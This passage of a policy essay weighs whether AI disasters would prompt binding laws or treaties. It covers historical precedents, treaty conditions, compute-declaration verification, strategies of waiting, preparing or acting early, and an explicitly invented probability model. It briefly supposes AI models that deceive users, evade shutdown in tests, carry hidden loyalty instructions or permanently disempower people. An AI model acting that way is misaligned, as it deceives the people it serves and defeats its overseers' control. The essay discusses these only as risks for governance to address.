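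Adding just one omitted case, the Chemical Weapons Convention, would raise the success rate after disasters to six out of ten. The convention, in force since 1997, followed mass killing with gas in the First World War and later conflicts. Wasil and colleagues report that it has 193 members and an inspectorate that makes both routine visits and visits in response to an accusation, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

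### Studies that include the failures

A fairer test is to take all events of one kind and then look for changes in the law. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did this for floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries. Governments had rated their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study compared the change in these ratings between 2007–11 and 2011–15 with each country's number of disasters, deaths, people affected and economic losses. Most countries' ratings improved, but they did not improve more in countries with more frequent or more severe disasters. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative.

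Governments may rate themselves too favorably, and the study covers only one kind of policy. Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) quotes Nohrstedt's own counterexample, that the Fukushima accident changed Japan's energy policy. A smaller study, of 15 extreme weather events in the United States, found more effect. Inquirer Technology's *Strong media coverage of natural disasters encourages policy change* (2020) reports that policy change in those cases depended especially on the number of deaths and the amount of media coverage.

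The worst disasters may even delay preventive laws. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters?*, model two opposing effects. A disaster makes voters more worried about the next one, but it also destroys wealth and leaves the government busy with rebuilding. If the disaster is severe enough, the second effect can outweigh the first. They offer the 1990 windstorms in western Europe as an illustration, not proof. In Luxembourg, where weather damage that year came to 3 per cent of GDP, the share of people seriously concerned about global warming rose by 30 per cent. Yet it was the only country in their sample that did not pass climate laws faster afterwards. Limits on AI developers would cost a treasury much less than cutting emissions, so the effect might be weaker for AI, but a government recovering from an AI catastrophe would still have little time for anything else.

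Two American studies look at legislatures. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, examined votes in Congress after Love Canal (a toxic waste site), Three Mile Island, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez spill. According to *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), he compared 15 bills that followed these disasters with votes on 380 pieces of environmental legislation between 1973 and 2002. On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills linked to a disaster. Sponsors may have responded to the disasters by proposing stricter bills than usual, so this result does not mean that the disasters prevented laws.

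The second study, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin's *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019), counts bills and enacted laws separately. Poliquin describes the data as covering more than 20,000 gun bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws in the 50 states between 1990 and 2014. A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in a state by 15 per cent, but had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. A shock can therefore help the party in power pass what it already wanted. After an AI disaster, a government could gain more control of AI without any new limits on itself.

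The evidence from finance is more favourable to the claim. In *Financial policymaking after crises*, Saka, Ji and De Grauwe studied 94 countries from 1973 to 2015 and found that financial crises can lead governments to regulate markets again. But such interventions were common only in democracies, which suggests that pressure from voters matters.

Treaties can also follow slow pressure. In *Nature's Law and Water Treaties*, Candau and Gbandi studied pairs of countries that share a river, comparing each pair with itself over time from 1961 to 2007. Rising temperatures made the countries more likely to sign a water treaty, and the effect was larger over decades than from year to year. In the final version of the study, one degree of warming raised the likelihood by 16.6 per cent. This fits DeLeo and colleagues' finding that accumulated experience opens more policy windows than single events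 do.

These studies suggest that disasters reliably increase concern and the number of proposals, but affect enacted law much less reliably. However, none of the studies covers rules on a new technology, and water treaties benefit both sides of a river, while limits on AI may not benefit all parties.

### Conditions for agreement

A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone treaties and COVID-19 suggests that a shock is most likely to lead to an international agreement when an institution with expertise and standing already exists, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and a solution is ready.

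Clear attribution explains almost none of the agreements that governments made in advance, because there was usually no harm to attribute. Even for ozone, scientists proved the cause only after governments had signed. Cross-border harm could explain the ozone treaties but not the protocol on blinding lasers, and countries can pass national laws without it. Existing institutions helped in several cases, including a framework treaty for the laser protocol and UNEP for the ozone talks, but the twelve Antarctic countries reached agreement without one.

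Nearly all the successes had a ready solution and aligned interests, but both factors should be interpreted with caution. A solution is easy to find when a rule only bars states from building something, and the Swiss amendment failed even though its text was finished. Explaining success by aligned interests is close to circular, because the best evidence that governments' interests aligned is often that they signed.

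The agreements made in advance suggest three further conditions. The first is that few parties hold the technology. Only two countries could have put bombs in orbit, and a handful of companies made most CFCs. The second is that what the parties give up has little value at the time or has a substitute. The third is that outsiders can check whether a line has been crossed, such as the one between a research station and a military base.

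The third condition has the best support, because Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tested a version of it on failures as well as successes. They divided the history of 24 weapon technologies into 29 episodes. For each, they asked whether an observer could tell military from civilian uses, and whether the technology was so widespread that inspectors would learn other secrets. States reached or imposed some agreement in 22 of the 29 episodes, but in only one of the five where military uses were hard to distinguish and the technology was widespread. That agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

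### How frontier AI scores

The scores below are for a treaty that would bind both the United States and China, as of December 2026.

| Condition | Score | Reason | Strongest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Partly met | The EU and the US have testing offices, but no global body has both powers' trust | The G20 could set standards for national regulators to enforce, as it did for banks |
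| Clear attribution | Partly met | Developers traced the 2026 break-ins to their own models | Developers hold the evidence, and OpenAI kept one hack quiet for weeks |
| Cross-border harm | Met | Models attacked systems abroad, and copied weights can go anywhere | Abuse of AI by a government may look like a domestic matter |
| Aligned interests | Not met | Washington rejects global controls and Beijing wants free choice of technology | Both have discussed notifying each other of incidents |
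| Ready solution | Partly met | Detailed bills exist, and the EU already has rules | None has yet restrained a developer in a crisis |
| Few holders | Met for now | A few companies build the most capable models | Theft or open release could add thousands of holders overnight |
| Low value of what is given up | Not met | Governments expect AI to bring wealth and military power | Some narrow limits would cost little today |
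| Checkable line | Partly met | Large training runs need many chips and much electricity | Software can hide what a model is for |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a treaty can survive a weak institution more easily than opposed interests. The prospects are better for a national law, because a legislature doesn't need Beijing's agreement and already has courts and regulators.

The score for value depends most on what the rule forbids. A cap on capabilities would make developers and governments give up what they want most from AI. A ban on hidden instructions that make a model loyal to one person would forbid something that no developer openly plans to sell and no elected leader can openly defend. In that way it resembles the bans on weapons that states did not yet want. It could also fail as the gas ban did, if a leader came to want such a model and nobody could inspect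 it.

### Whether AI has a line that outsiders can check

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in what they call the "dead zone", where states cannot detect cheating without intrusive inspection and cannot accept that inspection. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and the same code may run in banks, factories and other weapons. They conclude that attempts at control will face "insurmountable challenges". But they are extrapolating from data on weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is much of what AI does.

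Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Such a run needs chips, power and cooling on an industrial scale, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. The agreement would give each side warning without capping what either could build.

But Daley also describes how the checks could undermine their own purpose. Records of chip use would reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and which sites do military work. Each side would therefore restrict access, which would leave doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents would cite those doubts to demand closer inspection, and that would revive the fear of spying. Something similar happened in early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year for a full test ban and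 Washington asked for seven. The two sides later settled for a treaty that needed no inspections.

Training computation is also an imperfect measure, because some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without further training. A country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

Daley's case for declarations is stronger than a verdict of "insurmountable" suggests, but only for large training runs and only while both sides fear being surprised more than they hope to win. Declarations would reveal nothing about how a government uses a finished model against its own citizens.

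The fear of foreign spying largely disappears when inspections stay within one country, because a national regulator can examine a company's models and records without handing them to a rival power. The EU's AI Office is already allowed to do this. A rule that restrains the government is harder to check, because a president can order subordinate inspectors to stop. The checking would have to be done by courts, the legislature's auditors or some other body that the government cannot dismiss.

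## Waiting, preparing or acting now

People who agree that frontier AI needs binding rules disagree about when to seek them. Some would prepare now and expect to legislate after a crisis, while others would legislate before one. A third group thinks international controls are premature, or that governments should strengthen society's defences instead. Which approach is best depends largely on whether the first major AI disaster would leave anyone able to learn from it.

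### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House want governments to write "off-the-shelf" treaty text in calm conditions, because leaders in an emergency have no time to negotiate from scratch. A fixed core would cover the treaty's scope, main obligations and enforcement, and separate modules would cover different crises. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen, for example, would call for different measures from a market collapse. Governments could agree on a draft and postpone the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up.

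The plan also includes red lines, which are agreed limits on risk. Crossing one would activate a protocol, for example on reporting threats. Within each country, a law would give the government temporary powers, such as demanding data or restricting how an AI system operates, under conditions defined beforehand. Some of these measures need no treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover a financial shock caused by AI.

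Preparation of this kind helps only if a crisis comes in time and leaves governments able to respond. Even then, agreement might not be enough. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* points out that governments negotiating in good faith after an AI crisis would still face disputes over intrusive monitoring and enforcement. The Swiss reactor amendment failed after Fukushima even though its text was ready.

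Wilkinson and colleagues accept part of this criticism, calling their approach "explicitly second-best". They would prefer an agreement made in advance but think it is unachievable. Much of the preparation would also be useful without a crisis. An institute that can investigate a disaster can also investigate a near miss, and a legislature can adopt rules that have already been drafted without waiting for a disaster.

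### Acting before the next warning

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Other calls for early action came the same month. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that AI companies' own warnings make work on international law urgent. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) point out in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

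Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025) that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. All of that takes persuasion beforehand. On this view, waiting would be a mistake, and campaigners should do the same work now whether or not they expect a disaster to change minds.

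Binding AI rules are difficult to adopt before a catastrophe because the most powerful governments do not want strict limits. A paper proposing a draft ban on superintelligence, discussed below, concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Advocates of early action can reply that political will sometimes grows without mass harm. Public concern about AI rose after ChatGPT, and Congress had three strong bills before it by December 2026. They can add that politicians were able to wait for an oil spill before regulating tankers because a spill did not threaten their own lives or jobs. If politicians came to believe that AI threatened either, they might treat it more like a hostile power.

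The cases compared earlier support this reply for modest rules, but not for limits on what great powers value most. National laws on testing, reporting and outside audits are therefore more realistic early goals than a worldwide halt.

### The case against designing institutions early

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks most work on international institutions for AI is premature. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that the usual mistake is to look for a clever solution when the main powers have little reason to want any solution. It argues that smaller countries cannot make up for this lack of interest, because they know less about AI than the governments they would restrain, and because Washington or Beijing might see a proposal from them as a ploy to catch up.

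Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht cites an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the European Union's members between tiers. Governments that understood the stakes would have bargained hard over their tier, but few did.

Leicht argues that negotiations take years, and that a government's priorities change each time it realises AI is more important than it thought. The EU's AI Act began as technical regulation of a consumer market. When AI became a question of economic strategy, ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists and reopened settled questions. Talks would probably go worse if they began with deepfakes and ended with military power.

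Leicht expects narrow agreements to follow particular shocks or costs. One model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships once Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race and the United States had little need for more naval power. Another is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which addressed one risk from one country. He warns that leaders acting in haste can do great damage, as they did at Versailles in 1919. To avoid this, he wants experts to have short, modular proposals ready before a crisis.

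Leicht's advice overlaps with Chatham House's and shares its weakness, which is that the first great harm might leave no time for a meeting. The naval example also depended on favourable conditions. Battleships took years to build and rivals could count them, so governments could let the race continue until it became too expensive. A lead in AI might become decisive before anyone decided the race was too expensive to continue.

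In Leicht's defence, he expects many small openings for agreement, and some may come well before a catastrophe. The notification mechanism for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026 would be one such narrow agreement. The American rejection of new global controls that September also fits his account of the incentives. But his argument is about treaties, and it gives national legislatures little reason to wait.

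### Defences instead of controls

Others would put less effort into controlling AI and more into helping society withstand it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central". Resilience could mean better screening of synthetic DNA orders to guard against biological attacks, and paying experts to find flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids to guard against cyberattacks.

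Kapoor and Narayanan developed this case earlier in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. The June export order against Anthropic had at least some of them. A licensing statute would not bypass the normal process, because Congress would have debated and passed it.

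They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI does justify extraordinary measures. Thompson says AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. A government may therefore need the power to keep a product off the market.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such controls would gain only a few months, because other developers soon match the leading models. A country that relied on controls alone would be badly exposed when they failed. Toner similarly argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the computing power needed to reach a given ability keeps falling, so a government that wants to restrict that ability has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with enough land came under scrutiny.

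These are good arguments about misuse by outsiders, where even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare. They apply much less to misuse by those who control the strongest models. Screening DNA orders does not restrain a president or a frontier developer. The equivalent defences against them are independent courts, fair elections and soldiers who can refuse an unlawful order, and protecting these from AI would require binding rules. Resilience is also politically difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and that the US government has done poorly at both.

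### When nobody can learn from the first disaster

After every disaster discussed so far, people survived to investigate it and change the law. That might not be possible if AI's first great harm were permanent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says humanity could probably survive AI-assisted attacks, mass unemployment and even wars. It treats AI systems able to disempower people permanently as a different kind of danger, because nobody could recover from a failure and try again.

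Smaller failures may well come before a catastrophe, since clumsy systems usually fail before capable ones succeed. The break-ins of 2026 did some good as warnings of this kind. But a near miss can also reassure people. An AI that tries to deceive its users and fails, for example, may just seem funny. In a comment quoted below Elmore's essay, the writer Gwern notes that some people conclude from a narrow escape that the danger was exaggerated, since nothing bad happened.

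People could also draw the wrong lesson from a recoverable disaster. Elmore imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients. Each hospital would first report its own deaths, and one might blame a power cut while another blamed a faulty update. By the time investigators found the common cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. In a real case, scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. A pathogen designed with AI might carry no trace of its design process, and the best evidence could be in the records of a company with good reason to hide it.

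Even a correct explanation of a catastrophe might not lead to limits on AI. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, a government might reasonably buy more AI to defend itself. If a foreign enemy had launched the attack, public anger would probably focus on that enemy and strengthen the case for developing AI faster.

A successful seizure of power would leave no legislature free to respond, but a failed attempt can prompt lawmakers to act, as a near miss does. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside, some by climbing fences, and all 190 present voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it within hours and later lost office. In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to protect lawmakers' access to the chamber.

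South Korea adopted that rule because the legislature survived, and it survived partly because many soldiers were slow or reluctant to use force. Automated forces that obeyed every order would remove this protection.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A crisis that leaves the legislature intact could still weaken checks on the government. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described how the US government took on new powers during the two world wars and the Depression, then gave up some of them but did not return to its earlier size. He called this pattern a ratchet. The mechanism is plausible because officials, contractors and courts become used to a power while the emergency lasts. Wars and depressions do not explain all the growth of modern government, however, since voters also wanted pensions and schools when there was no crisis.

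The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The government secretly relied on one section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this in 2013, and Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015. The section had an expiry date from the start, but Congress renewed it several times before letting it lapse in 2020.

Governments do sometimes give powers back. Kapoor and Narayanan recount how American officials restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, until court rulings and the executive branch removed most of the restrictions. A scandal about a government's conduct can also lead to new limits on its powers. In the 1970s a Senate committee exposed illegal spying on Americans by the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency, and in 1978 Congress required court orders for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the country.

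The type of crisis therefore affects which rules follow. If officials were caught abusing AI, the response might be to limit their powers. A terrorist attack or a runaway model would more likely give them new powers, including control over the most capable AI. The powers that Chatham House wants to write in advance carry the same risk, which is why Wilkinson and colleagues add judicial limits and strict transparency. Those safeguards are easier to include before a crisis, when legislators can still refuse to pass the law without them.

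### An illustrative calculation

A simple model makes the disagreement about timing more precise. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose that recoverable disasters happen at a rate of *r* a year, and that each has a chance *s* of producing an adequate rule. Unrecoverable disasters happen at a rate of *u* a year, and legislatures adopt an adequate rule without any disaster at a rate of *a* a year. If these rates are constant and independent, the chance that the rule comes before an unrecoverable disaster is its share of the total:

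Chance that the rule comes first = (rs + a) / (rs + a + u)

Suppose a recoverable disaster happens every five years on average (*r* = 0.2) and one in four leads to an adequate rule (*s* = 0.25). Then *rs* is 0.05. If *u* is 0.02 and nobody legislates without a disaster (*a* = 0), the chance is 0.05 / 0.07, or 71 per cent. Campaigners for early laws try to raise *a*, while people who prepare for a crisis try to raise *s*.

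| | u = 0.02 | u = 0.05 | u = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (a = 0, s = 0.25) | 71% | 50% | 33% |
| Some early lawmaking (a = 0.03) | 80% | 62% | 44% |
| Better preparation (s = 0.5) | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| Both | 87% | 72% | 57% |

Preparation does slightly better than early lawmaking here, but only because recoverable disasters are fairly common. If one came every 20 years (*r* = 0.05) and *u* were 0.02, early lawmaking would raise the chance from 38 to 68 per cent, and better preparation only to 56. With these values of *a* and *s*, the two are equally useful when *r* is 0.12, or about one recoverable disaster every eight years. Someone who expects few usable warnings should therefore put more effort into early laws.

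A higher *u* lowers every figure in the table but makes both kinds of work more valuable. Early lawmaking adds about 9 percentage points when *u* is 0.02 and 11 when it is 0.10, and better preparation adds 12 and 17 respectively.

The danger may also grow as AI improves. Suppose *u* stays at 0.02 for five years and then jumps to 0.2. The chance that the rule comes before a catastrophe is then 35 per cent with waiting, 49 per cent with early lawmaking and 56 per cent with better preparation. Waiting has the lowest chance because an adequate rule then takes 20 years to arrive on average, so it would usually come after the five lower-risk years.

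Among other simplifications, the model assumes that an adequate rule removes the unrecoverable danger completely, and it treats *s* and *a* as separate, although a well-written draft could raise both. Misattribution would lower *s*, and so would emergency laws that gave a government more power without adequate checks.

### Triggers, review dates and ready-made drafts

Legislators who are unsure how dangerous AI will become can adopt a duty today that takes effect only when a defined condition is met. Bank regulators already use such triggers. Since the 2008 crisis, they have scored the largest banks. Wilkinson and colleagues note that a bank whose score passes a set level automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation. *International Agreements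 on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty on AI safety.

Triggers have a political advantage, because companies and governments more readily accept a duty they do not expect to face soon. Governments agreed to report nuclear accidents in 1986 for much the same reason. But a trigger that requires mass deaths would be useless against an unrecoverable disaster. To help prevent one, the trigger would have to be an earlier sign, such as a model that evades shutdown in tests or a developer that lets AI run most of its research.

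An independent body should also be able to decide whether the condition has been met, because a developer could avoid a trigger by not running the relevant test, and a government could decline to announce that it had crossed a line itself.

Review dates help when a rule may turn out to be too strict or too weak, but much depends on what happens if lawmakers do nothing. A sunset clause ends the rule unless they renew it, while a review clause requires them to reconsider the rule but keeps it in force until they change it. Sunset clauses suit emergency powers, although the PATRIOT Act shows that repeated renewal can keep a power in force for years. They work badly for checks on a government, because a leader who controlled a third of the votes or a single veto could end the check by blocking its renewal.

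Treaties can stay flexible by leaving details to later protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine this two-step approach for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. Others have written complete treaty texts. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, Miotti (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on training computation and emergency plans that governments would test in advance. The preamble to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents a ban on superintelligence as a way to prevent human extinction.

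Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published one of the most detailed drafts in November 2025. Under it, a council led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. It would have covered some freely available models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train.

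To enforce these limits, governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one.

A draft like this gives negotiators something specific to accept or amend, and its staged plan would let them begin with smaller steps. But its limits on computation, like any fixed limits, become outdated quickly. A threshold that seemed cautious in 2025 could be too loose by the time a crisis made governments willing to accept it. Scher and colleagues allow members to change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, but whoever keeps the draft ready would also have to revise it regularly before then.

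### The cost of aiming at the wrong danger

Acting early means acting on a forecast that may be wrong. The encryption controls of the 1990s were supposed to keep criminals and foreign enemies from hiding their messages. If they had lasted, they would have weakened the technology that now protects online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the sharpest version of this worry about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. If they are right, the main problems would be familiar ones such as inequality, and drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse". A strict licensing system, for example, could leave a few approved companies with most of the benefits.

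Such a system could also increase the risk of a seizure of power. If only a handful of developers may train advanced models, a leader has fewer organisations to take over. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", would mean giving up useful applications and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could be extinction. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely and abuse by governments fairly likely would have good reason to reject the same draft.

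The opposite mistake is also possible. Legislators who had just passed a large law to guard against terrorists and accidents might be reluctant to start another to guard against abuse by the government.

Some duties would be useful whichever forecast is right. Protecting employees who report dangers, requiring prompt incident reports and having outsiders check for hidden instructions all help to expose both a model that is out of control and a plan to misuse one that follows instructions. These measures cost much less than a halt, and a legislature could loosen them later without having lost a decade of research. But they would not stop a determined developer or government from building something dangerous, so anyone who expects an unrecoverable disaster soon will find them too weak.
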